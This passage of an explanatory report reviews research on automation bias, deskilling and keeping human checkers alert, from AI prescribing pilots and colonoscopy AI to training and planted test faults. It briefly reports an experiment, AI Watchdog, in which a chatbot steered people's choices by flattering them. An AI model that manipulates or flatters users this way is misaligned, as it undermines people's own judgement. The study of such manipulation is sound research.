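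It is uncertain how quickly people learn that lesson. In the life-support experiment, people who saw no failures trusted the aid more over time, but they did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings. In the earlier experiment with the same simulation, people sensibly saved time by gradually giving up readings that were useful but not essential, and they kept opening about 93.5% of the essential ones. But these sessions lasted only a few hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work.

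The operator in the Tempe crash knew her route well and was alone in the car because the company had stopped using a second operator. One crash cannot show that familiarity made her look away, but a company that reduces oversight because of a good record takes the same risk.

None of these studies compared a staged introduction with an immediate one. Their findings on how people react to a machine's record can help in planning the stages, but they don't show whether staging leads to fewer missed errors. A company with 20 similar production lines could test this by introducing the full system at once on ten lines chosen at random and in stages on the other ten. Six months after all the lines had the full system, the company could send the same number of brackets with known cracks down each line and count how many got through.

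### What people lose when the machine does more

Giving a machine more autonomy usually improves routine performance but makes failures harder to handle. Researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation in tasks such as flying, air traffic control and running industrial processes. They calculated rank correlations, where +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

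| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with degree of automation | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 | 12 |

The workload result is the least consistent, because two of the 12 experiments found a strong link in the opposite direction. Rank correlations also show only the direction of an effect, so a factory cannot use them to estimate whether it would lose ten minutes or a whole day of production in a breakdown.

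The trade-off was sharpest when a machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. People who choose each action themselves probably keep a better grasp of the situation. However, only two of the six experiments tested a breakdown, and both came from the same research group, so the −0.90 figure is much less reliable than it looks.

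One of those two was the first life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues. People whose aid carried out the repairs took 21 seconds on average to order one, compared with about 28 seconds for people who had to do some of the work themselves. After the researchers took the aid away, the people who had been carrying out the actions controlled the oxygen level by hand better than at the start of the day. Those whose aid had done everything were slightly worse than at the start. Both groups still diagnosed faults as accurately as before, so the loss affected only the part of the job that the machine had taken over.

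A breakdown is also easier to notice than wrong advice. In this experiment, a higher degree of automation made the breakdown harder to handle but had no clear effect on how many people followed the wrong diagnosis. A factory planning to introduce a system in stages would need to test how workers respond to both.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems behave in ways nobody can predict, and prefer to base design principles on evidence from realistic settings. Their objection is a good reason not to copy a recommended degree of automation from a laboratory. It also strengthens the case for staging, since a company that cannot predict the effects of the next step gains more from trying it on a small scale first.

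At the bracket factory, letting the camera scrap brackets is a bigger step than adding another line, because the camera would then choose the action as well as judge the bracket. A good record as an adviser shows how often the camera is right, but not how well the inspector would cope if it stopped working mid-shift after six months in which the inspector hadn't made the decision.

### Robots arriving in a semiconductor factory

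A staged introduction can look much less orderly to workers on the factory floor. In interviews, ten workers at a semiconductor factory described what happened before, during and after robots arrived. The robots load silicon wafers, the thin discs from which chips are made, into processing machines and return them afterwards. The workers had been at the factory for 16 years on average, and most were machine operators.

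Before the robots came, workers feared for their jobs and knew little about what the robots would do. Much of what they heard came from colleagues in areas that already had robots, who complained that the machines did not always do what they wanted. One worker said these complaints had given them a bad impression in advance. When a company introduces a system in stages, later users therefore start with trust or distrust picked up from earlier ones. The complaints they hear may be out of date if engineers have since fixed the faults.

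Training was short and took place beside the robot. In some areas the robot team trained only one or two people, who then taught the rest. Others learned by watching technicians or by trial and error, particularly on night shifts when no technician was there. One worker reported having to learn roughly 80% of the job alone. Workers trained this way may know how to restart a robot without knowing which of its mistakes are dangerous.

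Workers had expected the robots either to relieve them of work or to run entirely by themselves. Instead, workers had to clear the robots' errors, wait for them to finish and keep out of their space, and some procedures became more complicated. The job losses workers had feared did not happen, and their attitudes improved. But many felt that managers had presented them with a finished decision, and some admitted that they enjoyed it when the robots went wrong. They thought they could have warned managers about the problems if asked.

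These workers' pilot did not go smoothly. Their main contact with the robots was dealing with errors, so they had every chance to learn that the robots were imperfect. But most of the errors they described were obvious and stopped the work. Clearing a stopped robot may not prepare workers to notice one that keeps running and does something wrong.

The interviews rely on memory, and nobody measured how closely the workers watched the robots or how many errors they missed. Still, the interviews suggest some inexpensive improvements. A company could tell the next group of workers what went wrong for the last group and what has changed since, train people on every shift, and ask workers about likely problems before choosing where to put the robots.

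### What 100 error-free prescriptions can prove

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot that reduces human review in three stages. Nolla Health's AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults with acne. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before they receive it. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

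The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs, which limits the harm an error could do. The pilot lasts a year and depends on a state agreement that relaxes some rules for the company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

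Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. The AI's error rate could still be about 3%, because an AI that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 100 cases in a row right (0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times is 0.048). Statisticians call 3% the 95% upper bound. For any number of error-free cases *n*, the bound is the error rate *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

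which is close to 3 divided by *n*. After 500 error-free cases, it falls to about 0.6%. Even at that rate, an AI that issued 10,000 prescriptions would make about 60 errors.

The calculation assumes that the physician catches every error. If the physician catches only half, a clean record is weaker evidence, and the upper bound roughly doubles.

| Share of errors the physician catches | Upper bound after 100 cases with no errors found | Upper bound after 500 |
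|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 0.6% |
| Half | 6% | 1.2% |
| One in five | 15% | 3% |

If a physician catches only one error in five, 500 cases with no errors found are no more evidence of the AI's reliability than 100 such cases with a perfect reviewer. Physicians could easily miss errors because they see the AI's choice before making their own. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. A long run of good prescriptions could also make the physician less careful, so the record would look cleaner as the reviewing got worse. Including some prescriptions with known errors in the reviews would show how many the physician catches.

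A clean record is unlikely. According to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If physicians disagreed with four of the first 100 prescriptions, and all four were errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 9%. But some disagreements may only reflect a preference for a different cream. A pilot's organizers therefore need to decide beforehand which disagreements count as errors and how many errors would stop the pilot from moving to the next stage.

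The bound also applies only to patients like those already treated. If the AI mistakes a rare rash for acne and none of the first 500 patients has that rash, the error won't appear in their results. Those results could also be a poor guide to the AI's performance after a major software update.

Checking a weekly sample is a slow way to find problems. Suppose the physician reviews 20 prescriptions a week and the AI is wrong 1% of the time. A reviewer who catches every error would have an 18% chance of seeing one in a given week, and would wait five or six weeks on average for the first. A reviewer who catches half the errors would wait ten or eleven weeks.

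## Do workers lose skills, and does training prevent errors?

People who check a machine's work, or take over when it breaks down, need to know how to do that work themselves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation takes away the practice they need. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. Operators must then handle unusual cases without the routine work that used to prepare them.

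Bainbridge was mainly writing about industrial plants. When experienced operators change a setting by hand, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot and have to keep correcting. An expert who has spent years watching an automated process may be a beginner again, and usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal.

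She also worried about the next generation of operators. The people who supervised the first automated plants had once run them by hand and could still draw on that experience. Their successors would not have it, and she doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace it.

Losing a skill is a different problem from never learning it. An inspector who has spotted cracks for 20 years may get worse at it after an inspection camera is installed, while someone hired afterwards may never learn. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, calls the loss of an existing skill "deskilling". It describes deskilling as the easier problem to detect, because people do worse on tests they used to pass. A new inspector has no earlier score to compare with. The paper also describes deskilling as easier to treat, in principle, by bringing back the lost practice.

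### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious growths on the screen.

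*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the endoscopist used AI. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

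However, the centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors in a hurry may find fewer adenomas, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, criticises this gap because inspection time can strongly affect detection.

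Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything and did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

Much of the fall came from five female endoscopists, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The centres that started with the highest rates also had the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average without any change in skill, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened here.

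When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was still a lower rate than before they had it. The doctors may have become less skilled, with the AI making up for part of the loss. But the rate would also have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushing.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists another objection, that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a drop of almost half, which weakens the objection.

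Even if AI caused the fall in detection, lack of practice probably does not explain it. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and they still did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI made the doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. That would be closer to complacency than to forgetting, and more practice might not fix it.

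In the Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
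|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, though a small loss, to about 23%, would still be within the margin of error. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found no decline in the rate for examinations without AI over three years at a centre where half the rooms had it.

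Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any loss may be temporary and end when doctors stop using AI. This would fit an effect on effort, because doctors who no longer have AI must rely on themselves. But the Polish result may have had little to do with AI, and the evidence so far that experienced endoscopists lose skill is weak.

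### Learning a job with AI

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but showed no clear improvement after it was removed. Their combined rate was higher at the end than at the start, but the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. Three doctors with below-average rates had done few of the final examinations. The doctors had also gained about 17 months' experience by then, so without a group of similar doctors who never used AI, we cannot tell whether AI helped or slowed their learning.

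In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Developers with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it, according to the AI company Anthropic, where Tamkin works. They finished in about 23 minutes instead of 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill developers need to catch an assistant's mistakes. In the coding-agent experiment described earlier, beginners fixed only 17% of the silent defects, so a developer who learns less at the start may be worse at supervising an assistant later.

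Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people kept thinking about the code, for example by asking for explanations or asking only about concepts. In the other three, which included leaving all the coding to the AI, average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. Each pattern included only a few people, and they chose how to work, so better or more interested developers may have asked better questions.

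People took the quiz straight after the tasks, which lasted at most 35 minutes. Their scores therefore show that they learned less in their first half-hour, but not whether they would still be behind after a year in the job.

Using AI can also reduce people's later performance on tasks they may already know how to do. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask an AI for the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used AI performed worse and were less persistent. They may have become less willing to try, or the other group may have benefited from having just practised. It is very unlikely that the AI users forgot fractions during one short session.

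Outside experiments, an employer may not notice that new staff are learning less, because their AI-assisted work can look the same as anyone else's. Yao (2026) makes this point about competitive programmers in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. Yao followed 10,419 users of a practice website that does not enforce limits on AI, and checked who later qualified for contests that ban it. The results were consistent with people qualifying if they used AI to support their practice, but not if they used it instead of practising.

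New staff may also lose some contact with experienced colleagues. In interviews with 13 junior developers for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 said they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI had already told them. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and larger design decisions. Most said that learning with AI was shallower, though the study did not test what they knew.

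### Being told about failures and meeting them

Training might still help people notice a machine's mistakes. The simplest kind is more practice with the machine, but up to 60 minutes of practice did not reduce complacency in laboratory tests. This is not surprising if the machine never fails during practice, because people then learn mainly that it works.

A trainer can also warn people that the machine will sometimes fail, or let them see it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared these two methods using 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. The students supervised the simulated life-support system described earlier, helped by an aid that raised an alarm for each fault, diagnosed it and recommended what to do.

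The researchers warned all participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, one group saw it handle all ten faults correctly, while for the other group it raised no alarm for two of the ten. To make sure people noticed the missed alarms, the researchers asked them to write down every fault and told them after each 20-minute block how many they had detected.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before missing one. It later missed another, then gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault.

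| Result in the test | Only warned about failures | Also met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experiencing missed alarms in training greatly reduced omission errors at the first miss in the test. Each group had only about ten people, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second miss, the groups were almost equal, so the warned group seems to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had learned from training.

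The training therefore helped mainly by teaching people the lesson before a real fault, so they did not have to learn it from one. This matters a lot if the first missed alarm could injure someone. It could also help the bracket inspector, who may never hear about the first cracked bracket they approve. But the test was on the same day as the training, so it does not show whether the benefit would last until a failure six months later.

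The training made no difference to commission errors. About three-quarters of participants ordered the wrong repair, with almost equal numbers in each group. Both groups had checked the aid's earlier diagnoses equally poorly, opening about 60% of the relevant readings. Of those who followed the wrong diagnosis, 80% had not opened everything they needed to recognize the error.

In a companion experiment that Bahner and colleagues also describe, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead of failing to raise alarms. People who had met these wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than people who had only been warned. However, they did not look at the system more often when the aid reported no fault. Meeting either kind of failure made people more careful about that kind only.

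Checking more thoroughly does not always prevent errors, since some people opened every reading and still followed the wrong advice. The later life-support experiment gave some evidence that encountering a wrong diagnosis also reduces commission errors, but the benefit was hard to see in the longer sessions.

### Why the training is so specific

People seem to judge a machine's functions separately. Someone who has seen the alarm fail may trust the alarm less but has no particular reason to doubt the machine's diagnosis. Lee and See called this functional specificity. It is usually desirable, because a person who stopped trusting every function after one fault would reject a lot of good advice.

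Practising for one of these failures also gives little practice at the other, because they call for different habits. To catch a missed alarm, people have to check the readings when nothing seems wrong. A wrong diagnosis comes after an alarm, and to catch it they have to work out which readings could contradict it and then check those.

Distrust of one function does sometimes spread to others, as in earlier research by Muir and Moray that Bahner and colleagues cite. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues also had so few participants that it could have missed a small effect on commission errors. Still, they recommend that training include failures of every function, which is a sensible precaution.

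For the bracket inspector, this means practising with cracked brackets that get a green light and sound ones that get a red light. The trainer should also let the lens get dirty, so that the inspector learns what gradual failure looks like. After the training, the factory should count the sound brackets that inspectors scrap as well as the cracked ones they pass, because seeing the camera's mistakes could also cause algorithm aversion.

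Trainers can't demonstrate a failure that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge proposed teaching general problem-solving strategies instead, using known faults that are unfamiliar to the trainee. This approach is plausible, but the narrow effects in these experiments are a reason to test whether such strategies carry over to new faults.

### Manual work and reskilling

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Some operators may practise on their own initiative. At one plant she knew of, they switched the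 process to manual at night unless a manager was there.

The experiments described earlier give some support for regular manual work. People monitored automation better when it sometimes handed the task back to them, and they kept up their manual skills better when they carried out the actions themselves. But the Polish endoscopists were already doing almost half their work without AI. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

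Manual work also provides little practice with rare problems. Suppose the inspector examines 200 brackets a shift without the camera, and one in 1,000 is cracked. The inspector will come across a crack about once every five shifts, and a rare type of crack perhaps once a year. A tray of 20 brackets that includes five known cracks would give more practice in a few minutes than several shifts of manual inspection. It would also show how many cracks the inspector misses, which ordinary production does not.

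An inspector whose job has changed also needs to recognise when the camera is failing, find out why, and know which defects it detects badly. The semiconductor workers described earlier learned much of this by trial and error, and the workers at the Slovenian cobot factory asked for more training in dealing with errors.

Companies can easily overestimate what people learn from reskilling with AI. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group attempted data-science tasks, and those with AI did better than those without it. But Shen and Tamkin, discussing the same research by Wiles and colleagues, report that the consultants' gains did not last once they lost access to the AI. The researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton", which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

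That may be good enough if the consultants will always have the AI and someone else can check the results, but not if they are supposed to find its mistakes themselves. A company that needs them to do so should test them without AI, since their assisted work will not show what they have learned.

Changing how an assistant behaves may help people keep thinking, but it has not yet made them better than people who learn without AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback prompting them to reflect on how they were using an assistant asked it for fewer answers, but they later performed no better without AI than people who had never had the assistant. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals and found that ways of working that preserved their understanding tended to leave more of the task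 unfinished. An employer who wants new staff to learn while using AI may therefore have to accept less output from them for a while.

Evidence that training reduces errors in real workplaces is scarce. Workers at the Slovenian factory said training had helped them, but nobody counted the robot faults they noticed. The trial of physicians trained in AI in Pakistan had no untrained group for comparison. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian endoscopy studies, told Scientific American that deskilling had no established solution.

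Many employers could test their training at little cost. The bracket factory could train half its inspectors, chosen at random, with examples of the camera's failures, and give the other half the usual course. Three months later, it could give both groups the same mixture of sound and cracked brackets, including some that the camera gets wrong in ways the training did not cover. Comparing how many cracked brackets each group passed and how many sound ones it rejected would show whether the training had worked, regardless of what the inspectors thought of it.

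## Do feedback, accountability and required checks keep workers alert?

An inspector who passes a cracked bracket usually hears nothing about it, just as if the bracket had been sound. A customer may complain two months later, but by then it may be impossible to tell who inspected it. The delay caused by checking is obvious every day, because work piles up on the second line. People can therefore come to believe from experience that skipping checks saves time and does no harm, even while faults are getting through.

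Better feedback may help keep workers alert. In the coding-agent experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had turned out before giving them three more. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. But they also had more practice by the second round, and there was no comparison group without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

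Participants' confidence was already a poor guide to their success, and it hardly changed between rounds. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But these ratings helped only in comparing one person's work on different tasks, because people who usually rated themselves highly did not usually check more than others.

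In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from patient outcomes that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The task was simpler than real practice, with only two possible actions for each patient. The researchers, who had not told the physicians whether the AI had been validated, suspect that the physicians assumed it made no errors.

### Making people answer for their decisions

Skitka's *Automation* gives some evidence for the social-loafing explanation that people share responsibility with a machine. In the simulated flight task described earlier, participants who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66).

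In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested with 181 participants whether accountability reduces errors caused by automation bias. People held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors than people who were not held accountable for anything. Accountability for speed did not reduce errors. Speed is much easier to measure than accuracy, but a factory that counts brackets per hour and not missed cracks is using the kind of accountability that did not reduce errors in the study.

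Accountability imposed from outside may help professionals less. In a cockpit study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that such accountability made no significant difference to pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots may also already feel so responsible for an aircraft that an experimenter's demands add little.

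An employer can hold inspectors accountable for accuracy only if it finds out about their errors. If it hears about only one missed crack in ten, which inspectors it punishes will depend mostly on luck.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reminding people to check an automated aid may have no effect. In a second experiment with the flight task, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction the aid gave half of the participants. These participants made as many errors as the other half. Telling people during training that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help either.

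Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to prevent them worked better. People who had it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they made just as many omission errors. Awareness of automation bias, which the EU AI Act tries to promote, may therefore help, although people who had the training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

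Designers can also make people think by changing when the advice appears. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of initially withholding an AI's suggestion with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI suggested an answer, but it overlooked the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people had to decide before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to see it. The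 researchers compared these designs with ordinary displays that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| | Ordinary display | Forced thinking | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Chose the right one when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Got the whole answer right, all meals | 35% | 33% | 17% |

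Forced thinking reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with no AI, and their overall results did not improve. Judging from the published averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary display and 67% with forced thinking. This drop could be due to chance. If it is real, a small loss on many good suggestions cancelled most of a large gain on a few bad ones. In that case, forced thinking is worthwhile mainly where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

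The three versions did not differ significantly. People found forced thinking more complex than the ordinary display (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not more difficult. They trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, though both differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

A forced wait of 30 seconds per item would also add more than four hours over 500 items. Having workers decide first adds much less time if they have to look at every item anyway. The bracket factory could keep the lamp off until the inspector had pressed "pass" or "reject". A busy inspector might then press "pass" every time just to see the lamp, so the factory would need to compare those first answers with the final ones.

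More effort may not always lead to better decisions. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered their choices, for example by flattering them. Without any protection, people followed its steering in 71.7% of choices. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. But when people also had to write a response, they did not do detectably better than people who got no warning. The researchers suggest that writing may have competed for the attention people needed to examine the message, though they did not test this. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

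*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment on mental health emergencies by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts. Giving them only part of an explanation, so that they had to think about the rest, reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation reduced it more. This fits the maze experiments, in which people relied less on wrong advice when it was easier to check.

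In medicine, deciding before seeing the AI's output may also make its use more acceptable to patients. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people reading about a consultation disliked the use of diagnostic AI unless the doctor had reached an independent judgement first. This does not show whether doctors make fewer mistakes that way.

### Adding a second reviewer

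Two people who check independently should catch more failures than one person. In the flight experiment with the "Verify" prompts, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to report, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% and their mistakes were unrelated, about 10% of the events would be missed by both.

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. In each pair, one member flew the simulated aircraft while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. A related study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

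The second person was busy and saw the same advice, so the pair's mistakes were probably not independent. Each may also have left some of the checking to the other. Skitka describes an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

A second reviewer is therefore likely to be more useful if they work separately, without seeing the first person's decision or the machine's output. This roughly doubles the cost of checking, but an employer could do it for a random sample. Inspectors would also learn about some of their mistakes from the disagreements, which rarely happens in ordinary work.

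### Hiding known faults in the work

Airports use threat image projection to give screeners feedback on threats they almost never see. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, a message immediately shows whether the threat was a test. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that a message also appears if the screener misses the test image.

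People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, so the tests could help by making threats less rare. They could also give workers continued practice on the job, similar to what trainees get when an instructor shows them a machine's failures.

The best evidence so far indicates that the tests measure performance well. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the test images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another. Neither result shows that the tests make screeners more alert, which would require a comparison with similar screeners who were not shown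 test images.

The X-ray machines at that airport also lacked automatic explosives detection, so the screeners had no decision aid to rely on. The bracket inspector's situation is closer to one that Maguire and Dunn evaluated for the US Federal Aviation Administration, where operators used a scanner that detected explosives automatically.

The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar operators and industrial inspectors. Evidence that it reduces missed faults in factories is much harder to find.

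### What ten test faults a shift can show

Suppose an inspector checks 500 items a shift and only one has a real fault. The inspector gets almost no practice at spotting faults. Over 20 shifts, they check 20 faulty items. If they catch 16, the factory doesn't know about the other four, so it cannot calculate a detection rate.

Now suppose the factory adds ten known faults to each shift. Faults rise from 0.2% of items to about 2%, and 20 shifts provide 200 tests. If the inspector catches 160, the detection rate is 80%. The standard error, which measures how far chance might move that figure, is

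√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.028,

or about 3 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 74% and 86%. If the test faults are as hard to find as real ones, the factory can also estimate what it is missing. Sixteen real faults found at a rate of 80% imply about 20 in total, so about four got through.

To find out whether the inspector relies too much on the camera, the factory has to give some cracked brackets a green light. It should also give some sound ones a red light and count how many the inspector scraps, because people differ in how readily they raise an alarm. Among the 333 cabin baggage screeners Hofer and Schwaninger studied, the share of bags that set off an alarm without containing a test image ranged from 0% to 19%. A screener at the high end will catch more test images without being any better at recognising them.

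A factory also has to recover its test brackets. An inspector who catches 160 of 200 test brackets lets 40 cracked ones through, ten times as many as the four real ones. Airport software can remove a test image from the screen, but a factory would need to mark the brackets in a way the inspector cannot see, then collect every one before delivery.

The tests must also be difficult enough. Hofer and Schwaninger found that cabin baggage screeners detected nearly all the test images, so the scores did little to distinguish better screeners from worse ones. Even after seven months, screeners' scores on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33. With harder images for checked baggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month. Realism is another problem. Screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the test images looked artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating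 Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that such images may undermine the method. A factory inspector could similarly learn to recognise a test bracket that is used repeatedly.

### Consent, stress and surveillance

Inserting faults into ordinary work tests workers continually. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners knew about the tests. EU rules require extra training for those who score too low, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results.

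Workers can reasonably object that a few tests may decide their pay. Researchers measure a test's *reliability* as the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 test images gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners caught fewer than 90% of them on average. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its new reliability is

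*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

By this formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images, or 17 shifts at ten tests a shift. Reaching 0.9 would take about 390 images, or 39 shifts. The numbers would differ in another workplace, but a ranking of inspectors based on one bad week mostly reflects chance.

An employer may not need individual scores. Ten inspectors who each get ten tests per shift produce 200 results in two shifts, which is enough to show whether the team is missing too many faults. Team results can also help identify causes that no inspector controls. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study of airport test data in which detection fell after ten minutes when workload was high. Shorter turns at the screen would address this better than reprimands.

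Detection scores do not show how stressful the tests are, so employers should also ask staff about stress. They should tell workers in advance that the tests exist, what they measure and who sees the results. Announcing the tests need not spoil them, because screeners still do not know which bags contain one. Individual consent is a weak safeguard when workers could lose their jobs for refusing, which is a reason to agree the rules with their representatives as well.

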